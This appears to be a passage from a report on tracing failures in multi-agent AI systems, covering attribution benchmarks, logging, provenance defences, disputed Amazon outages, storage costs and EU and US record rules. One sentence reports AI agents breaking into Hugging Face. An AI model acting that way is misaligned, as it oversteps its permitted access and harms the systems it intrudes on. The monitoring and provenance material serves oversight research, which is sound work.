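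Planted errors can also be too easy to find. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program to read each step of an agent's reasoning without seeing the others. It found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in runs from two agent systems. On another benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. A company choosing a tool to diagnose its own agents should therefore look for results on natural failures.

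Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Suppose a tariff lookup returns a false 0 and the agent that checks tariffs approves it. *LongRCA Bench* would blame the lookup, where the error began. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the checking agent, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. The importer needs to know about both failures to make repairs.

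Chen and colleagues also measured how much incomplete records hamper the search. With full records of 220 failed runs, including each agent's inputs and the system's configuration, their standard method found the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, as in Who&When, it found the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33%. A company that logs only its agents' outputs therefore loses much of the evidence it will need to trace an error.

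### The Amazon outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. Engineers met on 10 March to discuss them. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

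Amazon disputed the reports, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed systems that let one team's mistake have too broad an effect.

The company also denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document changes and get two reviews. Both accounts can be true if the rules applied to every change, whether or not AI was involved.

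The disagreement about the cause may also come partly from differences in definitions and dates. If an engineer makes a change on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted but not AI-written. Git would record the engineer as the author, and Agent Trace would probably classify the code as human, but neither would record the advice. The note also covered several months, while Amazon's statement covered outages within about a week. A record of what the tool read and the advice it gave the engineer could clarify its role in the one incident, but Amazon's statement includes no such record.

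The disputed explanation has already entered the public database that lists the Moonwell case. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), another AI-generated summary, presents AI-assisted code changes as the established cause and includes Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which the company says was not involved. Researchers who count AI incidents from such databases may treat a disputed cause as settled.

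### Whether provenance stops errors from spreading

Provenance can stop an error from spreading if a program reads the record and acts on it. For example, an optimiser can leave out a supplier whose tariff arrives marked as a fallback. The claim-tracking defence in *From Spark to Fire* labels unverified claims as they pass between agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks where the values in sensitive tool calls came from. A harness with this information could refuse to place an order that depends on an unverified tariff.

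A complete and accurate record of how a value was produced may still not show that the value is wrong. For supplier C, the record might show that a reviewed version of `tariff_rate` received the right product code at 2:10 a.m., returned 0, and passed that rate to the cost table, but omit the failed lookup. The detail could even lead an agent reading the record to trust the 0 more.

Provenance is more useful for limiting the damage after somebody discovers an error. If the importer can list the affected orders within an hour, it may be able to cancel some before they ship, whereas most of the goods will probably have arrived if the search takes a month.

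### Cost, privacy and legal duties

Storing agents' records costs little compared with having a model read them. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied failed runs whose logs had a median size of about 1 megabyte, or 286,000 tokens. A thousand such runs a day would fill about 1 gigabyte. On a different set, with logs about a third as long, having Claude Opus 4.8 look for the cause once cost $1.59 per run. Prompting it to keep looking for new evidence raised the cost to $3.43 per run and its score from 0.482 to 0.543, where 1 is perfect. At the higher price, analysing a thousand runs a day would cost $3,430 daily.

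More searching can also reduce accuracy when there is little left to read. On the short Who&When logs, it lowered GPT-5.5's step accuracy from 51.6% to 43.7%. But large investigations may need several passes. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before. A company can save money by storing every record and analysing only failed runs, but it won't know to analyse a run that failed silently.

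Full records also contain whatever the agents read, which may include customers' details, confidential prices and passwords. The EU's data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Leaving out the agents' inputs would protect privacy, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the full messages and delete them after a set period, while keeping the code versions, run identifiers and tariff rates that a recall needs.

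The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and requires the companies that provide or use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that buys garden pumps would normally fall outside these rules. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

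US customs rules also generally require importers to keep records of each shipment for five years. These records show what duty the importer owed, but not which version of `tariff_rate` left that duty out of the plan. Six months of logs may also be too few to trace a silent failure. AXA Rosenberg's error ran for about two years before an employee noticed it, so logs from its first 18 months could have been gone by then.
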